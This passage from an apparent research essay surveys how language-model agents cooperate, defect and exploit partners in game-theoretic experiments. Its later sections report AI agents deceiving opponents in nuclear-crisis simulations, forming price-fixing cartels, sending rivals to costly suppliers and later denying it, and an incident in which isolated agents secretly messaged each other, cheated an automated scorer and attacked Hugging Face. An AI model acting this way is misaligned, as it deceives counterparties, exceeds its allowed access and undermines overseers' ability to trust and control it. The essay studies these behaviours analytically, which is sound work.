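Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues argue that nobody can fake the reciprocator's signal, because the signal is the cooperative behaviour itself. Other players would detect a cheat posing as a cooperator after it defected a few times.

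But a cheat could defect only some of the time. Suppose Alice gives every other round. Each gift raises Bob's belief that she is a reciprocator to 66 percent and each refusal lowers it to 50 percent, which is still above one third, so Bob always gives. Ignoring accidents, Alice earns 2.5 points a round and Bob 0.5, while two reciprocators would earn 2 each. Two imitators like Alice would earn 1 each. An imitator therefore earns half a point more than a reciprocator against either kind of partner, so imitators would take over and the average score would fall from 2 to 1.

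Bob is fooled because his list of possible partners contains nobody like Alice. In the published simulations, the reciprocator's list included every type in the tournament. If Bob's list included imitators, he would soon recognise her, but a new imitator could then find another pattern he had not considered. Adami and Hintze expect this kind of arms race whenever players treat their own kind differently from others (*Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything*, 2013).

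### What becomes of extortion

Adami and Hintze mainly study the family of rules that includes extortion, in which one player forces an unequal split on the other. Two extorters end up defecting against each other, and each earns 1 point a round.

In the hospitals' game, an extorter with a multiple of 3 earns 3.73 points against an unconditional cooperator, while another cooperator would earn 3. Extorters can therefore invade a population of unconditional cooperators. But against an extorter, a cooperator earns 1.91 points and another extorter earns only 1, so extorters do worse as they become more common. They stop spreading when they make up four ninths of the population. Both types then average about 2.5 points.

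Other opponents eliminate such rules. A win-stay, lose-shift player repeats its last move if that move earned 3 or 5 points and otherwise switches. Adami and Hintze tested it against a related rule that holds every partner to 2 points.

| Points earned | Against the score-fixing rule | Against win-stay, lose-shift |
|---|---|---|
| Score-fixing rule | 2 | 2.45 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 2 | 3 |

The score-fixing rule beats win-stay, lose-shift 2.45 to 2 in every match between them, but it still dies out because win-stay, lose-shift players do much better with each other.

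Stewart and Plotkin (2013), in *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, identified the rules from the same family that replace extortion. A generous player always cooperates after mutual cooperation. If the partner defects, both end up below the mutual-cooperation score, but the generous player loses more. Such a rule can resist any invader, under weak selection, if the partner's loss is at least

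(N + 1)/(2N − 1)

times the generous player's own, where N is the size of the population. This is about 0.58 for ten players and approaches one half in large populations. So the successful rules are forgiving, but defecting against them still costs something. In simulations that allowed every rule with a one-round memory, all but very small populations spent over a hundred times longer near these generous rules than chance would predict.

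In very small populations, extortion was common and generosity almost absent. If only two players compete, one gets ahead by beating the other, even if both do badly. Suppose Hill's agent extorts Lake's, and Lake compares itself only with Hill. Lake sees that Hill gets better results and buys the same agent, and both hospitals then earn 1 point a week. If Lake had compared itself with a thousand hospitals, it would have found pairs earning 3 points each.

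### Selection by developers and users

In all these models, a strategy spreads because it earns more for the player who uses it. An AI model may instead spread because it is cheap, pleasant to use or good at programming, and users can reward bargaining skill only if they notice it. The people with weaker agents in Anthropic's *Project Deal* did not notice the difference. Selection for strategic modelling may therefore be weak among consumers and much stronger among firms that track what their agents earn.

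New strategies also arrive differently than in the evolutionary models, where they mostly appear at random in one player at a time and have to spread from there. A developer designs changes and can update a very large number of agents overnight. This matters most where the outcome depends on the starting mixture, as in the contest between optimists and immediate takers. There, a company with a large market share could push the whole population to either outcome with a single release.

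Many of those agents would then meet copies of themselves, but most of the evolutionary results depend on a mixture of types. In Devaine and colleagues' work, agents that modelled others only shallowly coordinated badly with identical partners because they were identical. Reciprocators, however, do best with other reciprocators.

Most of these players have a fixed depth of reasoning, but an AI agent's depth can change with the prompt or the description of its opponent. Longer reasoning also costs money, so Stahl's maintenance cost applies here. A hospital might pay for deep reasoning when it negotiates an annual contract and switch it off for the weekly glove order.

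## Do more capable models cooperate less?

Several experiments from 2025 suggest that longer reasoning makes language models less cooperative, which would give Hill and Lake a second reason to switch it off for the weekly glove order. But a larger study from April 2026 found that cooperation depends more on which company made a model than on the model's size or whether it reasons at length. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in the tasks the researchers gave the models.

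### Reasoning in one-round games

*Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) first tested GPT-4o in a public goods game with three other players. Each player has 100 points and either keeps them or puts them in a pot, which is doubled and split equally among all four. A player who contributes gets back only 50 points from their own contribution, but if everyone contributes, each player ends with 200. The prompt set no goal and described strategy, trust and future interaction as uncertain.

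GPT-4o contributed in 96 of 100 trials when it answered directly, but in 33 when it had to write out 15 steps of reasoning first. Asking it to reflect on its first answer and respond again also cut contributions by more than half. In one trial with five steps, its last step was to "consider uncertainty and ensure self-interest", although nobody had told it to be self-interested.

Li and Shirado then compared four pairs of models. Each cell gives the percentage without extended reasoning, then with it.

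| Pair | Cooperated in prisoner's dilemma | Contributed to the pot | Points given away in dictator game |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o / o1 | 95 / 16 | 96 / 20 | 50 / 42 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash / Flash Thinking | 96 / 3 | 100 / 2 | 47 / 30 |
| DeepSeek-V3 / R1 | 3 / 0 | 23 / 0 | 49 / 28 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet / with extended thinking | 100 / 96 | 99 / 93 | 41 / 32 |

Every figure falls with extended reasoning, but by very different amounts. DeepSeek-V3 hardly ever cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma even without extended reasoning, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet nearly always cooperated even with it. Only the Claude pair is clearly the same model with reasoning switched off and on.

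In the dictator game, one player divides 100 points with a recipient who has no say, so there is nobody to predict, yet giving fell in all four pairs. Predicting the other player doesn't help in the other two games either, because both are one-round dilemmas. Reasoning seems to have made these models act more like players who care only about their own points, but these results don't show that the models became better at modelling others.

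The reasoning models were also sometimes less willing to enforce cooperation. In one game, a player could give up 6 points to take 30 away from someone who had robbed a third player. GPT-4o did so in 98 of 100 trials and o1 in 59. But in the DeepSeek and Claude pairs, the reasoning version punished robbery more often.

Li and Shirado also had groups of four play the public goods game for ten rounds, without telling them how many rounds there would be. Groups of only GPT-4o gained 3,932 points on average and groups of only o1 gained 740, apparently out of a possible 4,000. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by contributing less. But o1 became more generous when it played with GPT-4o, and GPT-4o became less generous. Groups with two of each ended with cooperation below 50 percent.

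### More reasoning, larger contributions

Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, ran a longer public goods game with seven agents per game. In each of 15 rounds, every agent received 20 tokens to keep or contribute, and chose whether to join a group whose members could pay to reward or punish each other. The prompt again gave the agents no goal.

Four models without reasoning training, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, contributed between 13.7 and 18.7 tokens on average. None were free riders, which the researchers defined as agents contributing 5 tokens or fewer. OpenAI's reasoning models contributed less, with averages of 5.4 tokens for o1-mini and 9.2 for o1-preview, and more than half of their decisions counted as free-riding.

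The results for o3-mini complicate this. The researchers ran it at three levels of reasoning effort, which varied the amount of reasoning without changing the model.

| o3-mini's reasoning effort | Average contribution | Free riders | Tokens earned per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 9.3 | 7% | 43.7 |
| Medium | 11.1 | 0% | 41.5 |
| High | 12.6 | 30% | 37.0 |

Agents contributed more at higher effort, the opposite of what the paper's title suggests, but their groups were not better off. At high effort, about two thirds of decisions were large contributions and most of the rest were free-riding. Earnings fell below the 40 tokens each agent would have had if nobody had contributed or punished. Punishment probably accounts for much of the loss, since each token spent on it also removes three from the target.

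### Asking for a prediction

Gunal, Lin and Bouneffouf, in *Theory of Mind in Prisoner’s Dilemma with Small LLMs*, came closer to testing whether thinking about a partner reduces cooperation. Six small models played ten-round games of the prisoner's dilemma with the hospitals' payoffs, under instructions to maximise their points over the whole game. In half of the tournaments, the models also had to predict their partner's next move.

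| Model | Cooperation when giving a move only | Cooperation when also giving a prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon 3B | 90% | 0% |
| Llama 3B | 36% | 8% |
| Qwen 3B | 66% | 49% |
| Llama 8B | 58% | 54% |
| Qwen 7B | 69% | 74% |
| Falcon 7B | 51% | 57% |

Gunal and colleagues conclude that models often become more distrustful when a prompt makes them consider the other player. But the prompt forbade any reasoning and required a list with the model's own move first and its prediction second. A language model writes its answer in order, so the stated prediction came too late to inform the move. The change from a one-word answer to a list may itself have affected Falcon 3B.

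Qwen 3B probably cooperated less because of its partners. The three smallest models played against both each other and simple programs, and the other two defected almost all the time once they had to predict their partners' moves. After any given outcome of the previous round, Qwen 3B was at least as likely to cooperate as it had been before it had to predict. It was also the most cooperative of the three when predicting, and its predictions were the most accurate of any model in the study, at 81 percent.

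In *Playing repeated games with large language models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4 played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with people. Mutual cooperation rose slightly when GPT-4 predicted the other player's move before choosing its own, but people's average scores did not clearly change.

Without that step, GPT-4 cooperated in all ten rounds with a copy of itself, but if a partner defected once, it never cooperated again. When Akata and colleagues told it that the partner would defect once and otherwise cooperate, it defected in every round. When they told it that players sometimes make mistakes, it started to forgive. Knowing more about a partner therefore made GPT-4 less cooperative in the first case and more cooperative in the second.

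### Longer memories

An agent needs some memory to reciprocate, so one might expect more memory to help it cooperate. *The Memory Curse* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this by varying how many past rounds seven open models could see, from none to 80. Copies of the same model played together in the prisoner's dilemma, a public goods game, the traveller's dilemma and a trust game. Each game lasted up to 500 rounds, with a 99 percent chance of continuing after each round. The prompt told the models to aim for the highest long-term total.

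With no memory, most models cooperated little, and a memory of one or two rounds usually raised cooperation sharply. With longer memories, cooperation fell in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game. Most of the decline was in the three games other than the prisoner's dilemma, where five of the seven models cooperated in almost every round at every memory length from one round upwards. The small model GPT-OSS-20B was an exception in that game, cooperating in 92 percent of rounds when it could see two past rounds and 21 percent when it could see 80.

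To find the cause, the researchers kept 80 rounds in view in the trust game but replaced 78 of them with invented rounds of mutual cooperation. Cooperation recovered substantially in all five models they tested, so the problem was what the models remembered, not the length of the text. A single defection can provoke retaliation, and both stay in view for many rounds when the memory is long, whereas agents that remember only two rounds soon forget and can start again.

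As their memory grew, the models also wrote less about trust and future benefits in their reasoning, but no more about betrayal or risk. The researchers therefore trained Mistral-7B on examples of forward-looking reasoning from the public goods game. With 80 rounds in memory, its cooperation rose from 50 to almost 100 percent in that game and from 35 to 100 percent in the trust game, which was not part of the training. The researchers had selected the examples for their style of reasoning, but 98 percent of them ended in cooperation, so Mistral may have learned to cooperate as well as to look ahead.

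Cooperation usually fell less when the models answered without writing out their reasoning. In the most extreme case, Llama 3.3 70B cooperated 7 percent of the time with written reasoning and 100 percent without it. That gap is far from typical, because the researchers picked out the game with the largest gap for each model.

Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *SODE*, describe a simpler way in which reasoning can go wrong. In a 30-round prisoner's dilemma, the small reasoning model Qwen3-8B often calculated its payoff for one round only. If the partner cooperates with probability p, cooperating earns 3p on average and defecting earns

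5p + (1 − p) = 4p + 1

This is always more than 3p, so the model defected. The arithmetic is right for a single round but leaves out how the partner will respond in the other 29.

Jung and colleagues then added one sentence to the prompt, a reminder that the best choice for one round may not give the highest total. The reminder widened the gap between Qwen3-8B's cooperation rates with generous and extortionate programs from 53 to 80 percentage points. The model now kept cooperating with the generous programs and still soon stopped with the extortionate ones, so it had been able to reciprocate all along. The reminder did not help Llama 3.1 8B, which has no reasoning training.

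### Twenty-five models in the same games

The main evidence against a simple link between capability and defection is *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, by Felipe Affonso. It covers 25 models from seven developers in 38 games. The models' average cooperation rates across ten games that test cooperation ranged from 1.5 percent (GPT-5 Nano) to 71.5 percent (Claude Opus 4.6). Their scores for strategic depth, from five games such as the guessing game and the centipede game, varied much less, from 0.54 to 0.90.

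Affonso describes the range in cooperation as 48-fold, but that figure is large mainly because GPT-5 Nano's cooperation rate is close to zero. Cooperation still varies far more than strategic depth on a fairer measure, the standard deviation divided by the mean. This is about 0.5 for cooperation, calculated from the published rates, and 0.11 for strategic depth.

The measure of depth has a flaw, however. In the paper's version of the 11–20 game, both players get what they request if the requests add up to 20 or less, and otherwise only the player with the lower request gets anything. Two requests of at least 11 always add up to more than 20, so the first case never occurs. Each player therefore gains by undercutting the other until both request 11, but the paper gives 15 as the equilibrium.

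Affonso reports that a model's developer explains more of the variation in cooperation than its size, reasoning or generation. Even so, the developer is a poor predictor of how cooperative many individual models are.

| Developer | Models | Range of cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 6 | 39–72% |
| OpenAI | 8 | 2–54% |
| Google | 6 | 8–57% |
| DeepSeek | 2 | 31–37% |

Anthropic's four larger models have cooperation rates of 69 to 72 percent, while its two small Haiku models have rates of 39 and 40 percent. Affonso suggests that Anthropic's training produces more cooperation in more capable models, but the large and small models played different partners. The nine larger models in the study played only fixed programs such as tit-for-tat, with one trial for each combination of game and program. The 16 smaller models also played each other, with five trials per combination, so they often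 played models that rarely cooperate.

The published data allow a correction for the difference in the models' partners. Claude Opus 4.6's partners had cooperated in 72 percent of the preceding rounds, compared with 50 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5's partners. Haiku cooperated 68.5 percent of the time after a partner cooperated and 5.1 percent after a partner defected. If it had responded the same way to Opus's mix of partners, Haiku would have cooperated 51 percent of the time instead of 37, compared with 68 percent for Opus. These figures exclude first rounds. The difference in partners may therefore account for nearly half of the gap. The correction is approximate because partners such as tit-for-tat also respond to how the model treats them.

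Some comparisons between generations have a similar problem. Affonso reports that cooperation among OpenAI's models fell from 50.3 to 1.5 percent over four generations, but this compares GPT-4o Mini with GPT-5 Nano, which belongs to a smaller class. Cooperation still fell among the Mini models alone, from 50.3 to 38.5 and then 6.3 percent. OpenAI's larger models show no steady trend, with GPT-4.1 at 53.7 percent, GPT-5.3 at 23.0 and GPT-5.4 at 48.4. Among Google's Flash models, cooperation rose from 8.3 to 28.5 and then 56.8 percent, but Gemini 3.1 Pro (35.7 percent) cooperated less than Gemini 3 Pro (56.2 percent).

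The effect of reasoning on cooperation is hard to judge from the full list because the study classes GPT-5 Mini, GPT-5 Nano and Gemini 3 Pro as models without thinking, although their developers designed all three to reason before answering.

### What the last round shows

Most of Affonso's games lasted ten rounds, and the prompt stated the total number of rounds and the current round, so the models could tell which round was the last. The table shows how often some of the models cooperated.

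| Model | Round 1 | Round 9 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 56% | 57% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 61% | 32% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 87% | 54% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | 47% | 1.5% |

According to the paper's notes, this analysis used 7 to 20 games per model. The exact percentages for Opus 4.6 don't fit so few games, but they do fit the 72 cooperation games the paper lists for it elsewhere. Seventy-two games is still a small sample, though large enough to distinguish 57 percent from zero.

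The 57 percent is an average over all partners, including programs that always defect. Over the whole game, Opus 4.6 cooperated 93 percent of the time after a partner cooperated and 4.5 percent after a partner defected. It probably treated the last round much like any other and kept cooperating with partners that had cooperated with it. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) reports that Claude 4.6 also cooperated with generous partners at the end, while GPT-5.2 reliably defected and Gemini 3's behaviour depended on conditions.

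Affonso suggests that Anthropic's models value cooperation for its own sake. They would then have a cooperative disposition, a trained tendency to cooperate that doesn't depend on calculating the payoff in each case. The models' written reasoning partly supports this, since it mentions fairness and mutual benefit even in the last round. But Affonso acknowledges that a model that didn't apply backward induction would make the same choices. Akata and colleagues also found that GPT-4 did not change its play in the last round, and took this as a sign that it might lack backward induction and long-term planning.

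To reason correctly about the last round, a player needs only the first step of backward induction, which is to notice that nobody can retaliate afterwards. Researchers could ask Opus 4.6, outside the game, which move would earn it more in round 10. If it answered correctly and still cooperated during the game, a cooperative disposition would be a better explanation than a failure to reason about the last round.

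Gemini 3 Pro clearly took that first step. Affonso compares its play with the model by Kreps and colleagues, in which players build a reputation and give it up near the end. A simpler explanation is that it played like a level-1 player in Ho and Su's model, who cooperates for nine rounds and then defects. GPT-4.1, which has no reasoning training, played much the same way, so this pattern does not require extended reasoning.

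### The same model in different experiments

A few models appear in more than one of these studies, and their results differ widely.

| Model | One-round prisoner's dilemma (Li and Shirado) | Share of tokens contributed (Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues) | Ten cooperation games (Affonso) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 96% | not tested | 8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3% | 72% | 31% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0% | not tested | 37% |
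| Llama 3.3 70B | not tested | 94% | 20% |

Llama 3.3 70B also cooperated in nearly every round of the prisoner's dilemma in *The Memory Curse*, as long as it could see at least one past round. Someone who had read only one of these papers could reasonably call the model very cooperative or rather uncooperative, depending on which one they had read.

Different instructions do not explain most of these differences in cooperation. Neither Li and Shirado nor Affonso gave the models a goal, yet Gemini 2.0 Flash cooperated 96 percent of the time in one study and 13 percent of the time in the first round of the other. The wording of the choices may matter more. Li and Shirado described cooperation as giving points to a partner and always called it Option A, while Affonso listed the payoffs and changed the labels at random. Sobotka and colleagues had already found that some models favour an action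 labelled A.

An instruction to maximise points doesn't reliably produce defection either. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (Gao and Raffo, 2026) gave five small open models this goal for a 100-round game, and Qwen 2.5 7B cooperated in every round. GPT-4 remained unforgiving when Akata and colleagues added explicit goals to its prompt. Affonso planned to vary the goal but did not do so at scale, which leaves a gap in the evidence on newer models.

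The length of the game should matter more, since only repetition gives a selfish player a reason to cooperate. Consistent with this, DeepSeek-R1 never cooperated in 100 one-round games but did so 37 percent of the time in Affonso's mostly repeated ones. Tewolde and colleagues also found that recent models mostly defect in one-round dilemmas. But when Jung and colleagues paired small models with strangers for one round and gave them no information about their partners, the reasoning models cooperated 60 percent of the time and the non-reasoning models 20 percent.

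People also cooperate more when they keep the same partner. In the human data Gao and Raffo used for comparison, cooperation averaged 56 percent in fixed pairs and 28.5 percent when partners changed every round. The five language models did not follow this pattern. Qwen cooperated in every round in both conditions, and Gemma 7B's cooperation fell only from 93 to 88 percent. Microsoft's Phi Mini MoE rose from 28 to 50 percent when the prompt said that partners would change.

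Those high figures are weak evidence of goodwill. Cooperation was always "blue" and always listed first, so a model that always picked the first option would have looked perfectly cooperative. The "changing" partner was also a single agent without memory. Still, the results suggest that weaker models can cooperate because their choices depend little on their situation. A more capable model might respond to how long the relationship will last, cooperating less with a partner that will never return and more with one it will meet many times.

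### Is capability the cause?

"More capable" can mean larger, newer, better at reasoning or able to remember more, and most of these studies change several of those at once. The best causal evidence comes from comparing the same model with different amounts of reasoning.

| Model | Game | Cooperation with less reasoning | Cooperation with more reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Public goods, one round | 96% | 33% |
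| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Prisoner's dilemma, one round | 100% | 96% |
| o3-mini | Public goods, 15 rounds | 46% of tokens | 63% of tokens |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Ten cooperation games | 39.8% | 39.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Ten cooperation games | 28.5% | 26.5% |

The last two rows show that deeper strategic reasoning about other players doesn't have to reduce cooperation. Affonso found that switching on thinking raised both models' scores for strategic depth, but they cooperated about as much as before. These are small models from 2025, so the same may not hold for the strongest current ones.

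Reasoning can reduce cooperation, as it did with GPT-4o. The effect seems to depend on what the model takes its goal to be and how far ahead it looks. Qwen3-8B defected when it calculated the payoff of one round but reciprocated when reminded of the whole game. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated until the round in which defecting became safe. In both cases, better calculation would protect cooperation only as long as cooperating gave the model a higher payoff. Opus 4.6's play in the last round suggests that training may be able to make cooperation last beyond that point, but none of these experiments tested this by varying a frontier model's training.

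The practical risk for the hospitals is that upgrading an agent changes its willingness to cooperate as well as its ability. Affonso gives the example of a company that upgrades a purchasing agent from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini, and says the new agent would defect 33 times as often. In the paper's own figures, the defection rate rises from 49.7 percent to 93.7 percent, which is not quite double but would still be enough to end the arrangement over the gloves.

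## Do models exploit partners they can predict?

A model exploits a partner when it gains at the partner's expense by using a prediction of how the partner will respond. An upgraded agent that over-ordered every week, whatever Lake's agent did, would leave Lake with fewer gloves but would not be exploiting it. To show exploitation, we need evidence that a model predicted its partner's response, that it chose its action because of the prediction, and that the partner lost as a result.

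The hardest part is showing that a model's prediction led to its action, since its stated explanation for a move may not be what produced the move. Changing the prediction and seeing whether the action changes is a better test than relying on that explanation. Akata and colleagues did roughly this with GPT-4, which defected in every round after they told it how its partner would play.

That partner was a simple program. When language models deal with each other, the losses are often easy to see, but the predictions behind them usually aren't.

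### Nuclear crises with a forecast every turn

In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), three models played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. Each turn, a model assessed its opponent, forecast the opponent's next action, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. The actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war, and Payne scored each one on a scale from −95 to 1,000. The models saw only verbal descriptions of the actions, not their scores.

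| | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average forecast error, in points | 85 | 149 | 97 |
| Forecasts within 50 points | 66% | 51% | 59% |
| Actions within 50 points of the signal | 72% | 50% | 75% |
| Actions at least 50 points above the signal | 18% | 24% | 10% |
| Games won against other models, no deadline | 6 of 6 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Games won against other models, deadline | 2 of 6 | 3 of 8 | 6 of 8 |

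This study therefore provides direct evidence of prediction, which most studies lack. Claude's forecasts were the most accurate and erred about equally in both directions. GPT-5.2 underestimated its opponents' aggression by 43 points on average, and Gemini overestimated it by 55. These figures are hard to interpret, though, because the gaps between steps on the scale are much larger at the top than at the bottom. Forecasting a diplomatic protest (3) when the opponent raids the border (50) counts as accurate, while confusing the two most serious nuclear threats (850 and 950) counts as an error of 100 points.

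Claude's actions matched its signals 84 percent of the time below 200 points, but between 200 and 500 points, 70 percent of its actions went further than it had signalled. Payne interprets this as a strategy of building trust at low stakes and betraying it at high ones. Part of the pattern comes from grouping turns by the action taken, because turns on which Claude went further than it had signalled tend to land in the higher groups, even if the gaps between signal and action are random.

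These signals also probably could not deceive anyone about the move they accompanied. One appendix describes them as a way to communicate within a turn, but under the detailed procedure, each player sees the other's signal only on the next turn, after both have acted. If so, a false signal could affect a model's reputation but not the opponent's move on the turn it was sent, though the models may still have been trying to deceive.

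One passage comes close to meeting all three parts of the test. In a summary of the study, *Shall we play a game?* (2026), Payne quotes Claude's private reasoning before a sudden nuclear escalation: "They likely expect continued restraint based on my previous responses". Claude added that its move "exploits that miscalculation". Claude therefore stated a second-order belief and used it to justify its action. The opponent's loss follows from the rules, under which any territory one side gains is lost by the other. But the prompt required Claude to justify its action in writing and relate it to the forecast, so Claude might have escalated anyway and fitted the reason afterwards.

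The scoring makes that a real possibility. The side that took the more aggressive action generally gained territory, in proportion to how much more aggressive it was. Escalating therefore tended to be the better choice whatever the opponent did, much as defecting is in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, although combat also wore down both sides' forces. The scoring may also help explain why no model ever chose any of the eight available concessions.

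Another episode looks less like exploitation on a close reading. After 18 turns of relative restraint against Gemini, GPT-5.2 launched a nuclear strike that ended the game, while Gemini was expecting an all-out conventional attack. Payne describes GPT-5.2 as turning its reputation for restraint into a weapon. But GPT-5.2 signaled the same action it chose on that turn (725), and the simulation's random accident rule raised the action to all-out war. Its reasoning also shows that it expected a large nuclear attack from Gemini and meant to match it, so it wasn't taking advantage of a partner it believed to be harmless.

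The assigned roles also complicate the results. The prompts described one leader as cautious and intellectual and the other as unpredictable, cunning and dramatic. Payne replies that each model played both leaders and kept its own style, and GPT-5.2 indeed never described unpredictability as a strategy. But according to its footnote, one quotation Payne gives as an example of Gemini's "madman" reasoning came from Claude playing the unpredictable leader.

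In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, Panda and Reddie (2026) argue that games like these provide data on language models, not on how people would behave in a crisis. They also suspect that models escalate because published writing on nuclear strategy covers threats and resolve much more than backing down. That would affect the models' reasoning as well as their moves, since a model trained on a lot of deterrence theory can easily write about exploiting an opponent's expectations. The simulation shows that a model can combine a forecast, a belief about the opponent's expectations and a move that fits both, but it can't show how often a model would do this without being asked for a forecast.

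### Stronger and weaker bargaining agents

Project Deal gives good evidence that the partner lost out, but little evidence about anything else. Anthropic ran four parallel versions of its employee market, and in two of them a coin flip decided whether Claude Opus 4.5 or the smaller Haiku 4.5 represented each person. Because the assignment was random, the model itself probably caused the difference in results. People with Opus completed about two more deals each. For the 44 items that Opus sold in one of these two markets and Haiku sold in the other, Opus got $3.64 more on average. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bike when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did.

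Opus's estimated overall advantage was about a fifth of the median price, both when selling and when buying. That would be a serious handicap for a hospital that bought everything this way, but the people affected hardly noticed. Twenty-eight participants had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other. When they ranked the results without knowing which model had produced them, 17 preferred Opus's and 11 preferred Haiku's. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance about a third of the time. The survey covered only the people, so we don't know whether the Haiku agents could detect that they were getting worse deals.

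We also don't know whether Opus's advantage came from predicting the other side or from asking for more. Participants had told Claude in interviews what they wanted for their belongings and what they would pay for other people's, so researchers could ask each agent to guess the other side's limit before every offer and check the guess against the interviews. If Opus guessed more accurately, and its offers changed when researchers gave it a different estimate, prediction would explain at least part of its advantage.

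### Price agreements in a simulated market

Andon Labs, a company that tests how AI models run businesses, has models compete in Vending-Bench Arena. Each operates a simulated vending machine for a year and can email, trade with and pay its rivals. The competitors in the July 2026 round were GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3, an open-weight Chinese model. They used pseudonyms, which hid each model's identity but not the fact that it was an AI.

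All three were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle. According to a TechCrunch report quoted by Reece (2026), Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15, and when the others agreed, it cut its own price to $2.14. It gave up one cent of a 65-cent margin for the chance to win every customer who compared prices. A level-1 player makes the same move in the traveller's dilemma. Sol could predict its rivals' prices from the agreement, and a price exactly one cent lower makes little sense except as a response to that prediction. So this case plausibly meets the first two parts of the test, even without a recorded forecast.

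The loss is harder to measure because the final balances also reflect a year of other decisions. TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, gives them as about $7,400 for Sol, $7,000 for Opus 5 and $3,200 for Kimi K3, so Sol's lead over Opus 5 was small. (Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) puts Opus 5 first with $11,182, but TechFeed gives that amount as Opus 5's average when it ran a machine with no rivals.) Customers would have lost from the price floor and gained slightly when Sol broke it, so cooperation between the agents was not good for everyone.

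Models used other tactics in earlier rounds. According to Futurism, Claude Opus 4.6 sent competitors to expensive suppliers, denied it months later, and sold chocolate bars at a considerable markup to rivals desperate for stock. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* quotes Claude Fable 5 on a plan to supply a rival while "locking him into a dependent relationship". Fable 5 inferred what the rival needed and based its plan on that need, though the quotation alone doesn't show how much the rival lost.

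In other simulations by Andon Labs, Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If the two models were equally inclined to collude, a gap that large would still occur about one time in ten. The company also suggests that Fable 5 may have formed more cartels simply because it dealt with the other agents much more, rather than because it was more cunning.

### Partners that models did not exploit

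GPT-5.2 played a copy of itself in one of Payne's crises with no deadline. For 40 turns, neither side went beyond announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons, and one slowly lost a little territory. Each could have exploited the other's long record of restraint. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 listed "keeping nuclear thresholds distant" among its aims, so its goals explain its restraint better than a failure to predict its opponent does. Claude's game against its own copy ended in a knockout after seven turns.

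Agents have also given up their own success to help other agents. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents on separate cybersecurity tasks, some of which were impossible by mistake. The agents were supposed to be isolated, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages and worked together to cheat the automated scorer. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI systems, investigated with the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), describes agents that ran experiments likely to make them fail their own tasks, so that others could learn from the results. Some of these experiments sent back information only after the agent had finished, when it could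 no longer benefit.

Many of these agents, however, thought they had little to lose, because they wrongly believed that the scorer would disqualify them for a shortcut they had already taken. One agent with a large budget left hesitated to end its run early. Others urged it to do so, and it agreed after reasoning, "Our own utility maybe already near zero." Another agent, which still had a score to protect, called off its experiment because it put the risk to its own task at perhaps more than 20 percent and decided that the experiment would add too little. But in an interview cited in *Reward sacrifice in the Hugging Face incident may generalize*, Cotra said that some agents had solved their tasks legitimately and still helped the group.

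That essay proposes that the agents learned this behaviour from training that rewarded whole groups. Suppose five agents each receive a reward equal to the group's number of correct answers. An agent with a 20 percent chance of solving its own task gives up 0.2 points of expected reward by abandoning it. If what it learns raises the other four agents' chances by 10 percentage points each, the group gains 0.4 points, so training would reinforce the sacrifice. The agent might then do the same in a test where agents don't share a score. OpenAI has confirmed that it trains agents to work together, but not that it uses this reward.

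A commenter on the essay suggests instead that the agents sacrificed because they were trained to follow a coordinating agent's instructions. If so, sacrifices should depend on how hard other agents push, whereas if group rewards are the cause, sacrifices should depend on how much the group stands to gain. Some of the cases fit each explanation. Sociology researcher Or Rubin, quoted in i24NEWS's *AI agents are learning to work together* (2026), adds that models trained to be agreeable may give way under repeated pressure.

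*Self sacrifice in an AI agent swarm is individually rational* argues that even selfish agents could have made these sacrifices. Before the agents knew which of them would have to give up their tasks, they all stood to gain by agreeing to a lottery in which a few would lose and many would benefit. But nothing forced the losers to keep the agreement. The essay's author later accepted that common training methods may produce agents that would back out, and now finds the sacrifices "a bit mysterious".

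The recruiting could also count as exploitation. Some agents were assigned to find others with little budget left, and they argued that an agent whose score was already lost had no reason to refuse. They chose targets by how much those agents had to lose and tailored the argument accordingly. If a target's score was still safe, the recruit hurt its own score for information that helped the recruiter's side. METR (2026) cautions that the investigators had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable, so any count of such cases would be uncertain.

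GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the models exchanging messages in this incident, and it is also the model that broke its own price agreement in the Arena. It isn't clear whether the agents that gave up their tasks were running on Sol. But the incentives differed, because Sol's rivals in the Arena lost any customer who chose its machine, whereas an agent in OpenAI's test lost nothing when another agent passed.

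### How much do instructions to win explain?

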